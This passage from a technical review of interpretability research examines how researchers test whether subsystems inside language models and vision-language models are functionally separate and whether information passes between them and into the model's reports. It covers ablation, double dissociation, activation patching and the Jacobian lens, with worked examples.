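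Armstrong and colleagues describe the subject results as flat, which seems too strong. They report that damage to the target subject was never more than 2.4 times the damage elsewhere in any model. But their own ranges imply that the model that lost only 3.1 points elsewhere lost at least 12.1 on the target subject, a ratio of nearly 4. Han and colleagues found similar ratios for physical and social reasoning. The two studies therefore conflict less than they first appear to, especially since they chose neurons differently. Armstrong and colleagues chose them by activity, and a neuron can be equally active on every subject but affect the answer in only one. They also compared topics, while Han and colleagues compared kinds of reasoning, and a question about cells may need much the same reasoning as one about a treaty.

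Even the clean result for languages depended on the choice of tests. Zeroing the code neurons did little damage, on average, to the other three kinds of text, but it lowered scores by 16 to 24 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems in English. Armstrong and colleagues used only 150 of these problems, and in one model zeroing random neurons raised the score from 30.7% to 36.0%, so the individual figures are noisy. Still, the drop was large in all three models. Someone who tested only the four kinds of text would have concluded that the code neurons matter only for code.

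### Neurons that are active together

Instead of choosing tasks in advance, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let an algorithm sort neurons and text samples at the same time. Each of the K modules consists of a set of neurons U_k and a set of samples S_k. The algorithm looks for the division F with the highest score

L(F) = ξ(F) × B(F), where B(F) = K / (sum over k of 1/(|U_k| |S_k|)).

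Here ξ(F) is the average activity of neurons on the samples in their own module, after rescaling to make neurons comparable. |U_k| and |S_k| are the numbers of neurons and samples in module k, so B(F) becomes small if any module is tiny. The algorithm moves each neuron to the module that raises the score most, does the same for each sample, and repeats until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The modules were easy to interpret. In the 3-billion-parameter model, a division into ten modules included one for algorithmic programming, and a division into twenty included narrower ones for tasks such as code analysis and debugging. In the largest model, a linear classifier using the average activity of 15 modules identified a sample's category 82% of the time, compared with 79% for modules from k-means, a standard clustering method.

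In this study, modules are "decoupled" if they are active on different text. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so the lack of overlap results from the method and is not evidence about the network. Yu and colleagues present the assignment as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function. They also plot each module's activity and find that its neurons respond most to its own samples, but the algorithm was built to maximise this. In the main paper, they assess the modules by activity and classification without disabling any of them.

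The bracket example shows that this notion is very different from functional independence. If text with many brackets is mostly code, and people mostly ask the model questions about code, the bracket tracker and the question-answering subsystem will be active on the same samples. The algorithm could then put them in one module even if neither affects the other.

### Directions instead of neurons

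In all of the work described so far, a subsystem is a set of units. Saha and colleagues argue that this confuses two claims, that no neuron is specialised and that the network's computation is not modular. They look for a matrix Q that turns the activation vector h into three blocks:

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest).

One block serves function A, another serves function B, and the third holds everything else. To ablate A, they set z_A to zero and convert the result back with Q⁻¹. They define three grades of modularity by what Q may do:

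- At the unit grade, Q may only reorder the neurons, so each subsystem is a set of neurons.
- At the orthogonal grade, Q may rotate the space but must preserve lengths and angles.
- At the linear grade, Q may also stretch and skew the space, up to a limit.

The grades are nested, so a network that passes a stricter grade also passes the looser ones. A two-neuron example shows how a network can fail one grade and pass the next. Let a and b be two values, each +1 or −1, that serve different functions. Suppose neuron 1 holds a + b and neuron 2 holds a − b, and later layers recover a as half their sum and b as half their difference. This network fails the unit grade because zeroing one neuron can destroy both values. Zeroing neuron 1 does so when a and b are equal, since neuron 2 is already at 0, and zeroing neuron 2 does so when they are opposite.

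The vector is a(1, 1) + b(1, −1), and these two directions are at right angles. If an experimenter removes everything along (1, 1), the vector becomes (b, −b), and later layers still recover b correctly but get 0 for a. Removing everything along (1, −1) instead leaves (a, a), so later layers recover a correctly and get 0 for b. The network therefore passes the orthogonal grade.

Now suppose that neuron 1 holds a + b and neuron 2 holds only b, and that later layers recover a by subtraction. To erase a without affecting b, the experimenter has to remove the component along (1, 0), and to erase b without affecting a, the component along (1, 1). These directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can put them on separate axes, and the network fails the orthogonal grade. It passes the linear grade because the map from (n₁, n₂) to (n₁ − n₂, n₂) gives (a, b), and the experimenter can then zero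 either value and convert back.

Saha and colleagues tested recurrent networks, which carry a state from one time step to the next. They scored each decomposition with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, smaller on-target loss − larger off-target loss).

The on-target loss is the accuracy a task loses when its own subspace is removed, and the off-target loss is the accuracy it loses when the other task's subspace is removed. In two of the networks, the tasks were to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus and to report the stronger of two stimuli. The networks differed in their activation function, which turns a neuron's input into its output. Softplus outputs are always positive, whereas tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1. Other tanh networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue determined which one they had to report.

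| Network and functions | Unit | Orthogonal | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, opposite direction and stronger stimulus | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

(The linear score in the first row should not be below the orthogonal one, since every rotation is a linear map. The search for the best map is imperfect.)

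The accuracies behind the last row help explain the index of 0.28. The intact networks scored about 87% on both functions. Without the motion subspace, they scored 51% on motion, which is close to guessing, and 84% on colour. Without the colour subspace, they scored 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The smaller on-target loss was about 31 points, and the larger off-target loss was about 4.

A flexible enough map could create a separation that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. Random maps with the same amount of stretching scored below 0.001 on the motion and colour networks, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.01. The index also stayed low, as it should, for pairs of tasks that share most of their computation, such as comparing two stimuli with and without a delay between them, and never exceeded 0.052.

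Two further results from the motion and colour networks bear on access. Using regression, Saha and colleagues found a single direction from which they could predict the strength of the motion evidence well (R² = 0.77), but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network hardly depended on it. When they removed the third block, which belongs to neither function, accuracy on both motion and colour fell to about 72%. The motion and colour subspaces can dissociate even though both functions depend on something they share, which might also carry information from one to the other.

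The evidence for transformers is weaker. Saha and colleagues write in their abstract that syntax and semantics "dissociate under subspace ablation" in language models, but their experiments on these models used retrieval, checking whether a sentence's nearest neighbours in the syntax subspace shared its grammatical structure and whether its neighbours in the semantics subspace shared its meaning. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, the syntax subspace's advantage at finding matching structures was 0.33 at the unit grade, 0.85 at the orthogonal grade and 0.94 at the linear grade, on a scale from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (the maximum). These results show that the two kinds of information lie along different directions, but not that the model can parse a sentence without the semantics subspace. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as the next step.

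A negative result also applies only to whichever of the three grades was tested. Armstrong and colleagues found no neurons selective for academic subjects, but they tested only the unit grade. A linear probe could identify the subject, so subjects may separate along directions. Testing whether the functions also separate there would require ablating those directions.

### Double dissociation and its critics

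Saha and colleagues call double dissociation the gold standard for establishing modularity. Unlike a single dissociation, it rules out differences in difficulty as the explanation. If damage to one subsystem impairs long division but not copying, this may be because division is harder and any damage would affect it first. That explanation fails if damage elsewhere impairs copying but spares division.

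*Neuropsychological Inference with an Interactive Brain* (Farah, 1994) questioned the "locality" assumption behind such reasoning, which is that when one component is damaged, the others go on working as before. If components constantly influence one another, damage to one can change how the rest behave, and a patient's symptoms may not correspond to the missing component. For example, some patients lose much more of their knowledge about living things than about artefacts, and others show the opposite pattern. This suggests separate stores for the two, but Farah and James McClelland had built a network that had stores for visual and functional knowledge and none for living things or artefacts. Damaging its visual store affected knowledge of living things more, because that knowledge depended more on how they look, while damaging its functional store affected knowledge of artefacts more.

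Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation without Modularity*, analysed a network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. Damage to the connections from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which pull a rough meaning towards the nearest familiar one, impaired concrete words more. No part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. Concrete words had richer meanings, so they gained more from the clean-up. Plaut also found that individual lesions of the same size and location could have quite different effects, and he warned against drawing conclusions from single patients.

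Defenders of double dissociation reply that their inference doesn't require separate modules to be the only possible explanation, which is the claim the critics refuted. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, argues that it is an inference to the best explanation. Plaut's network adds a rival explanation, so researchers have to compare the rivals in each case. Both networks also contained specialised parts, although these specialised in something other than the categories that the experimenters compared. The dissociations were therefore still evidence of some functional difference between the damaged parts.

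This reply works as a defence of functional independence, but it does not extend to claims about access. In Plaut's network, the clean-up connections work on whatever meaning the other connections produce, so the two damaged parts were in constant communication, yet they still dissociated.

Researchers who study artificial networks can also answer some criticisms that neurologists cannot. They can repeat an ablation as often as they like, which addresses Plaut's worry about single cases, and compare it with random damage of the same size, as Armstrong and colleagues did. Farah's objection is harder to answer, because an ablation may send the rest of the network activations that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason alone. An ablation can also look harmless because a backup component has taken over.

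### The bracket tracker under ablation

Suppose researchers run the full test on the invented bracket model and get these figures:

| Condition | Brackets closed correctly | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 95% | 89% |
| Bracket tracker ablated | 20% | 89% |
| Question-answering subsystem ablated | 95% | 24% |

The on-target losses are 75 and 65 points and the off-target losses are zero, so the double dissociation index is 0.65. This result is cleaner than most of the real ones above. The researchers then train a probe on the activations that the question-answering subsystem receives as input. The probe identifies the number of open brackets correctly 93% of the time. If the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

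These findings don't conflict, since the input can contain a count that the test questions don't require. To see what remains open, write the subsystem's input as h = s + cv, where c is the count, v is the direction that carries it, and s is everything else. If the subsystem begins by multiplying its input by a matrix W, it gets

Wh = Ws + cWv.

In one possible model, Wv = 0, so the count is lost at the first step and the subsystem cannot recover it later from this input. In another, Wv is not zero, and the subsystem uses the count whenever a question is about brackets. If none of the test questions was about brackets, both models would produce every figure in the table, as well as the 93% from the probe. But only the second could use this route to report how many brackets are open.

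More precise measurements of the same kind would not distinguish the two models, although they could reveal small effects that are not visible in the table. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 89% has a margin of error of about four points either way. The model may also become less confident in its answers without getting more of them wrong. Recording the probability it gives to the correct answer, as well as its accuracy, would help detect this.

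It would help more to add questions that depend on the number of open brackets. If ablating the tracker makes the model fail them, the two subsystems are no longer independent across the whole set of tasks, and the question-answering subsystem probably depends on the tracker's count. If the model still answers them correctly, it may be counting the brackets some other way. If even the intact model fails them, the count might never enter the question-answering subsystem, or it might enter without affecting the answer. The original dissociation is compatible with all these outcomes. Similarly, the separation that Han and colleagues found between language and reasoning neurons is compatible with a model that can describe its reasoning and with one that can't.

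## Testing whether information passes between subsystems

In the bracket example, the question-answering subsystem received the count in both versions of the model but could read it in only one. Researchers can rarely tell such versions apart by inspecting the weights, because a real subsystem contains many matrices with nonlinear steps between them. Patching the count is more practical, but the count may reach the subsystem by several routes, and testing one route doesn't show whether the others carry it.

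### How information can travel

Within a token position, information travels through the residual stream, and between positions it travels through attention. A head computes a query q at the position that is reading, and a key k_j and a value u_j at each position j that it can read. It gives position j the weight

w_j = exp(q·k_j / √m) / (sum over i of exp(q·k_i / √m)),

where m is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then transforms the weighted sum of the values and adds the result to the stream at the reading position. The bracket count can therefore affect a later position through the values, which determine what the head copies, or through the keys, which determine where it looks. If it acts through the keys, the count itself may never arrive. A head that looks for the line with three open brackets might copy only the name of the function on that line. A probe at the reading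 position would then find no count, even though the count had decided the answer.

The model can also write the count down and then read it. Most of the experiments below prevent this by making the model answer immediately, so they show only what information passes between subsystems without written steps.

Complete isolation is unlikely to arise by chance because all the layers share one stream. Suppose the stream has 4,096 numbers, and the matrix that computes a head's values reduces them to 128. That matrix maps at least 3,968 independent directions to zero, so the stream could hold a count that doesn't affect the head's values. But a direction picked at random will almost never lie entirely in the space those directions span. On average, 128/4,096 of its squared length (about 3%) lies in the part the head reads, and a subsystem with many heads and MLPs will read more.

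A faint trace of the count may still be useless to the subsystem, because the trace can be too weak to activate any neuron or can be cancelled by later steps. Training also makes some directions far more widely readable than others. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found that the directions that make a model more likely to say particular words fit the weights of other components more broadly than most directions do.

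### The test in four steps

Suppose we want to know whether B, the question-answering subsystem, uses the count from A, the bracket tracker, when B must immediately output the number of open brackets.

1. Decode the count from what B receives. Train a probe on activations at the layers and positions that B reads, and test it on new texts.
2. Patch the count at that same place, using its value from a text with a different number of open brackets. See whether B's answer moves to the new number.
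3. Patch the count where A writes it, then repeat the patch with the suspected route blocked. To block attention from one position to another, set the score q·k to minus infinity, which makes the weight zero.
4. Look for a second route. If B's answer still follows the patch, or B still gets the right number without it, the information must be reaching B in some other way.

Here is how the results might look for a text with three open brackets and a patch that supplies five:

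| Experiment | B answers "three" | B answers "five" |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 92% | 2% |
| Patch where B reads | 7% | 87% |
| Patch where A writes | 9% | 84% |
| Patch where A writes, no direct attention from B to A | 41% | 50% |
| Same, and no attention from B to the end of the line | 90% | 3% |

B plainly uses the count. With direct attention blocked, half the answers still follow the patch, because the model has also stored a copy of the count at the end of the line. In the last row, the patched count no longer reaches B, yet B gives the right answer 90% of the time, so it must have another way to find the number, such as attending to the brackets in the text. If the researchers had blocked both routes and looked only at B's accuracy, they might have concluded that B never used the tracker.

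If either route can carry the count alone, B's answers will still follow the patch when researchers block only one, so they need to block both together to show that B depends on them. Under each block, researchers should also check that B's answers about who wrote the letter stay correct, because blocking attention to a position cuts B off from everything stored there, not just the count.

| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
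|---|---|---|
| The probe fails | A reader as simple as the probe cannot get the count there | More complex readers, other places, and routes through the keys |
| The probe succeeds but the patch does nothing | B does not use this copy for this task | Other copies and tasks, or a patch that missed the right direction |
| B's answer changes, but not to the new number | The patch disturbed B | Whether B reads the count |
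| B's answer follows the patch | B can use the count in this form | Whether it normally gets the count this way |
| Blocking a route removes the effect | The effect depended on that route | Whether B has its own source for the count |

A patch that has no effect is hard to interpret unless the same kind of patch has an effect somewhere else. Without that comparison, researchers can't rule out that they could have patched the wrong thing.

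### One fact in two formats

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) made such a comparison in *Slot Machines*. They studied Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, on texts that describe several characters in turn. When the model reads "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", the tokens about Bob encode his trait and, in a different format, Alice's.

To find these formats, Bogdan and Lindsey trained a probe made of several linear classifiers and a router that learned which to use for each character at each position. The probe predicted the traits of all the characters so far, from 15 options. It was right 29.7% of the time with one classifier, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four. One classifier specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The two classifiers' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so a part of the model that detects "this character is tall" would mostly fail to detect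 "the previous character was tall".

They then tested whether the model uses the second format. The model is given the list Zed, Alice, Bob, Carol, David and asked who came after Alice. In a second version, Alice and Carol change places, so the answer is David instead of Bob. Bogdan and Lindsey copied activations from that version into the original, but only at the tokens about Bob and David. Alice's tokens were unchanged, but the tokens about David now encoded that Alice came before him. This moved the model's answer towards David. Patching the keys had a larger effect than patching the values, which suggests that a head finds the answer by attending to the character whose predecessor was Alice.

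The result was very different when they asked whether anyone in the list was tall. No one was tall in the original list, but Alice was tall in the alternative version. Copying the activations at Alice's tokens from the alternative version pushed the model towards "yes", but copying those at Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though a probe can find Alice's trait there. The same thing happened when the model had to name the tall character.

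So the model seems to use this copy to work out the order of the characters but not to answer direct questions about them. The comparison isn't perfect, because the question about order depends on the previous character's name, while the question about tallness depends on her trait. In another experiment, which does involve the trait, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighbouring characters had opposite traits, and altered the previous character's trait where the MLPs read it at the next character's tokens. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, so the trait in this format does affect some answers. Altering the keys and values at the same tokens did not have that effect. The MLPs therefore seem to compare the two traits at those tokens, so the final answer may depend on the result of that comparison without access to the trait itself.

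It is also possible that the model would use the copy if the trait were unavailable elsewhere. When the experimenters patched Bob's tokens, Alice's tokens still carried her original trait. Blocking attention to Alice's tokens and repeating the patch would show whether the copy can serve as a backup.

Some evidence that information can't pass between subsystems comes from sentences that force the model to store two facts on one word. In "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food", the word "food" completes a statement about each person. The model also reads "Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks", and then has to say who prepares or consumes what. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance, although most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. A model that stores only one of the two facts on each word and guesses the other would score 75%, so even a fairly high score does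 not show that a model stored both.

The newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best on the difficult version, but Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how. These models may read the second format more flexibly, or they may put the two facts on neighbouring tokens. Written reasoning is another way around the problem, because models often begin by restating such a sentence as two simple ones. Qwen3-32B may therefore be able to retrieve information after writing a few words, even when it can't retrieve it immediately.

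### Answers that arrive too late

Information can also be in a format that a subsystem can use but arrive after the layers that would process it. Completing "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which connects the two facts but does not appear in the prompt.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) tested six models from the LLaMA and Pythia families, with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters. They focused mainly on questions that a model got wrong although it could answer both halves separately. To check whether the bridge entity was present, they used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a different prompt and lets the model describe it in words. This gives better evidence than a probe would that the model can read the activation, because the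 model itself does the reading, although in an unusual context.

In LLaMA 3 8B, Biran and colleagues recovered the bridge entity from the position corresponding to the last token of "Imagine" in 46% of both the questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. But the entity first appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was correct and at layer 11.9 when it was wrong. They suggest that the layers that store facts about Lennon's spouse may already have run by the time Lennon appears. If so, the model cannot look up the second fact before it answers, because information cannot move back to earlier layers.

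To test this, they copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one at the same position and ran the rest of the network again. At least one choice of layers produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. This is strong evidence that the model often had the information it needed, but in too late a layer to use it. Some of the successes may be luck, though, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has up to 496 such pairs. Timing also can't explain every failure, since in two of the six models the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier on average in the failures than in the successes.

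Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the end of the question to the last token of "Imagine", seven layers at a time. With this method and two decoding methods, they detected information passing between the two positions in 78% to 97% of the correct cases. These figures count any case where at least one of the three methods gave a positive result, so in some cases they found only that the bridge entity could be decoded at the end of the question. Even where blocking attention changed the answer, it may have removed other information besides the bridge entity.

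More recent studies differ on whether the bridge entity appears before the final answer. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a sequence much like the one above. In the model it examines, the bridge entity is prominent by layer 5, and the final answer starts to rise at a later position after that layer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) finds that the final answer often becomes decodable before the bridge entity, and that this happens more often in questions with more steps. Either the models don't always use the bridge entity to reach the answer, or the decoding methods miss it when it first appears.

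A model can skip the bridge entity if it has learned a direct association between the start and end of the chain. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might have seen her name beside "United States" often enough to answer without working out the year. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training. Biran and colleagues instead removed part of each question and discarded the question if the model still answered correctly. Without such filtering, a correct answer is poor evidence that anything passed from the first step to the second.

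Training a model on invented facts removes the problem, because the model cannot have learned a shortcut beforehand. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one was real. So a model that can recall a fact when asked may be unable to use it as a step in a longer chain of reasoning, and this can depend on how it learned the fact.

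Newer models do much better with real facts. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested models on questions such as "Which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death?" Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4. The failures that Biran and colleagues found in 2024 were therefore limitations of particular models rather than a fixed limit on what transformers can do in one pass.

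### Image features that the language part does not use

Vision-language models have an unusually clear boundary between two subsystems. An image encoder turns a picture into vectors, a small network called a projector converts these into input for a language model, and the language model answers questions about the picture.

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models' answers with answers read directly from the encoder. In one task, the first image has one dot, the second has four, and the model must say which of the four marks the same point as the first image's dot. For the direct readout, they took the encoder's vector at each dot and chose the option whose vector was most similar to that of the first image's dot. The direct readout for the other tasks was equally simple, except that judging depth needed a small trained network. They also gave the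 full model a blank image to see how well it did by guessing.

These are the accuracies with the encoder DINOv2:

| Task | Options | Direct readout | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which object is closer | 2 | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Same point under different light or viewpoint | 4 | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Same art style | 2 | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Which image shows a different object | 3 or 4 | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |
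| Same part of a different object | 4 | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Part with the same function | 4 | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |

On several of these tasks, the model did no better with the image than without it. Fu and colleagues then looked for the point of failure. Their readout generally still worked on the image vectors after the projector and through most of the language model's layers, so the features were still present there. Training up to ten extra vectors placed before the question helped only slightly. They also fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately, changing the same number of parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model usually gave the largest gain.

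Most of the trouble is probably in the language model, but the readout's task was easier. The experimenters specified which parts of the image to compare and how to compare them, whereas the language model had to find the dots and work out what the question required. The features that survived through the layers give the answer after a short calculation, and the full model may have failed to do that calculation rather than failed to receive the features. Fine-tuning could have fixed either problem. The language model attended more to the dots after fine-tuning, so finding them was probably part of the difficulty.

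Sometimes the language model can use the information without retraining. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used attention in a model's deep layers to identify the relevant parts of an image, then masked the input to highlight them. This improved accuracy in four model families, including LLaVA and Qwen. Since highlighting was enough, the language model must already have been able to use what the encoder supplied.

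Results also depend on where researchers probe. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes probes on the value vectors at image positions, which are what attention passes on. For tasks that involve outlining objects, the information in these vectors grew over the first two-thirds of the language model and then fell steeply. A subsystem that reads only from the last few layers could therefore receive much less than a probe finds in the middle of the network. Fu and colleagues mostly saw no large drop before the final layer, but they used other tasks and a different readout.

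The failure can also run in the other direction. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) examines Qwen and Pixtral models that do better on the picture version of a task than on the text version. When given the text version, these models fail to use their visual representations. Their ability to use what they learned from images therefore depends on whether the task is presented as a picture or as text.

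### Subsystems that compensate for a missing route

In all of these cases, the information is present, but the system fails to use it for some purpose. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that two subsystems are isolated because removing the connection between them changes little.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated, a later layer often compensated, so ablation can understate a layer's contribution. Suppose layer 20 adds 3 points to the score of the right answer and layer 24 adds 1. With layer 20 ablated, layer 24 adds 3, so the total falls only from 4 to 3, and an experimenter who looks only at the total will think layer 20 contributes 1 point. If the experimenter instead holds layer 24 at its output from the intact run, the total falls from 4 to 1, which shows layer 20's real contribution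 of 3 points.

The same thing can happen between the parts of a vision-language model. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three models whose encoders are based on CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. They ablated the encoder's self-attention, through which the vectors for different parts of an image exchange information. The language model largely made up for the loss, so performance dropped only slightly. But in the intact models, the encoder's vectors already contained semantic information that the language model could easily read. A researcher who saw only the small drop could have wrongly concluded that the language model doesn't depend on this processing in the encoder.

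This can be reconciled with Fu and colleagues' finding that language models fail to use what their encoders provide, because the two groups tested different things. Recognising what is in a picture is much closer to what these models learn from captions than deciding which of four dots marks the same point.

Because the bracket model may compensate for a block, an unchanged answer has two possible explanations. B may never have used the tracker's count, or it may have used it until the block and then started recounting the brackets. Patching helps to distinguish these cases because it replaces the count but leaves the route open. If B was using the tracker, its answer should change to match the new count.

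### Patches that work through an idle component

Patching can also mislead researchers. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing an activation along one direction can alter a model's output as if a feature had changed, even though the model normally computes that output by another route. They called this an interpretability illusion and demonstrated it in a simple mathematical example and in language models.

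A version of their argument for the bracket model needs only three numbers. Let h₁ be the tracker's count, which B doesn't read. Let h₂ be a component that B reads but which is zero on all ordinary texts. Let h₃ be B's own count, which it gets by going back to the brackets. B's answer is

answer = 2h₂ + h₃.

On a text with three open brackets, the activations are (3, 0, 3), and B answers 3. On a text with five, they are (5, 0, 5). An experimenter now patches the first text from the second along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The activations have a component of 3/√2 along this direction in one text and 5/√2 in the other. Adding the difference, 2/√2, times the direction gives

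(3, 0, 3) + (1, 1, 0) = (4, 1, 3),

and B answers 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. The answer has followed the patch exactly, so B seems to read the tracker's count. But in this model B never reads it. The direction overlaps with h₁, which varies with the number of brackets, and with h₂, which affects the answer. The patch uses the variation in one to switch on the other.

Patching the components separately shows the problem. Replacing h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 3), and the answer stays at 3. Replacing h₂ alone changes nothing, because h₂ is zero in both texts. The value of 1 for h₂ is also suspicious, because no ordinary text produces it.

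In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also attributed the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The reply is a good reason not to dismiss a patch just because part of its direction has no effect on the output. But the three-number example is still a problem for someone who wants to know where B gets the count, because the experimenter in that example is right about what B can report but wrong about why.

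Copying whole activation vectors avoids this error, because each copied vector occurred naturally in another run. Bogdan and Lindsey did this in their experiments on the order of characters and on direct questions. They could not do it for questions about opposite traits, because the vector at Bob's trait would have carried over both Alice's trait and the model's conclusion that she and Bob conflict. Instead, they changed only the direction for the previous character's trait. Changing a single direction makes it clearer which information changed, but is more likely to create an activation that the model would never produce.

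## Testing whether information reaches the model's reports

A patch can show that one part of a model uses information from another part without showing that the model can state that information. When Qwen3-32B checked whether two characters had opposite traits, it used a copy of a trait, but that copy had almost no effect on its answers to direct questions. To test whether a model can report information, researchers have to change the internal state that carries it, ask the model for the information, and check whether the answer changes to match.

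Researchers also have to find an internal state before they can test whether it reaches the model's reports. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues worked backwards from the output to look for directions in the residual stream that make a model more likely to say particular words. They then compared how Claude models use information along those directions with how they use information elsewhere. They took the idea of a global workspace from a theory about how information becomes reportable in the human brain.

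### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel and largely independently. At any moment, a small amount of information enters a shared workspace, which broadcasts it to all of them. These include the processors that produce speech, so people can describe what is in the workspace. Information outside the workspace can still guide the processor that holds it, which is how people keep their balance without thinking about it.

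Dehaene and Naccache developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. They describe two signs of a workspace in the brain. One is ignition, in which the response to a stimulus either dies away or suddenly strengthens, spreads and sustains itself about a quarter of a second after the stimulus appears. The other is limited capacity, which explains why people absorbed in one task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

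If a language model had a workspace like this, it could report only what entered the workspace, so the theory would supply the sole-route premise. The theory would not supply the isolation premise, because any of its separate processors can pass its result to the workspace. Their separateness is therefore no reason to think that their results are unreportable.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens turns an activation from the middle of a network into a list of words. Gurnee and colleagues compute it for each layer.

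1. Take the residual stream vector h(ℓ,t) at position t, and work out how a tiny change to it would alter the final-layer vector h(final,t′) at that position and every later one. For tiny changes the relation is linear, so a matrix of rates describes it. This matrix is the Jacobian, ∂h(final,t′)/∂h(ℓ,t).
2. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that resemble the model's training text.
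3. Use the average in place of all the layers after ℓ, and score every token in the vocabulary as the model normally would.

In symbols,

J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final,t′) / ∂h(ℓ,t)], with t′ ≥ t

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J(ℓ)h)).

W_U is the fixed matrix that gives each token its score, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each token's lens vector is its row in W_U J(ℓ). Moving an activation along this vector makes the model more likely, on average, to output the token now or later.

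Because the lens averages over contexts, it misses effects that cancel out. Suppose a small change along direction u raises the score of "five" by 1 in each of four contexts. A change along direction w raises it by 3 in one context, lowers it by 3 in another, and does nothing in the other two. The averages are 1 for u and 0 for w, so the lens vector for "five" points along u, even though w has a larger effect in two of the contexts. Gurnee and colleagues want this result because they are looking for a general disposition to say a word, however the model uses the concept in a particular context.

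Because the lens averages over passages, it can miss information that a model states only in rare circumstances. If the bracket tracker's count raises the score of "five" by 4 when someone asks for the number, and only one passage in a thousand contains such a question, the count adds 0.004 to the average.

Two older methods also turn activations into words. The logit lens applies W_U directly, as if every layer used the same coordinates, and works poorly in earlier layers. The tuned lens trains a linear map to predict the model's final output, so it tends to skip intermediate steps. For one question, the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" and then the answer, "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from early on. Nanda explains that a trained map learns what the model will probably compute later, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger further reasoning.

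### Defining the J-space

A model's vocabulary contains more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors usually span the whole stream, and we could write any activation as a weighted sum of enough of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of at most k lens vectors, with nonnegative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less.

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 1) has its nearest point in the J-space at (3, 0). This point is the activation's J-space part, and the remainder is (0, 1). Their squared lengths are 9 and 1, so the J-space part accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at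 any layer.

The J-space has readable content from about layer 38, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. From about layer 92, it mostly contains the token the model is about to output.

### Swapping what the model reports

In the simplest test of report, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens readout. They then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations. If the matrix V has the two lens vectors as its columns, then

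c = V⁺h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, finds how much of each vector best reproduces h, and σ exchanges the two amounts. If c is (3, 0.5), the new activation has 0.5 of "Soccer" and 3 of "Rugby", and everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. The model now answered "Rugby".

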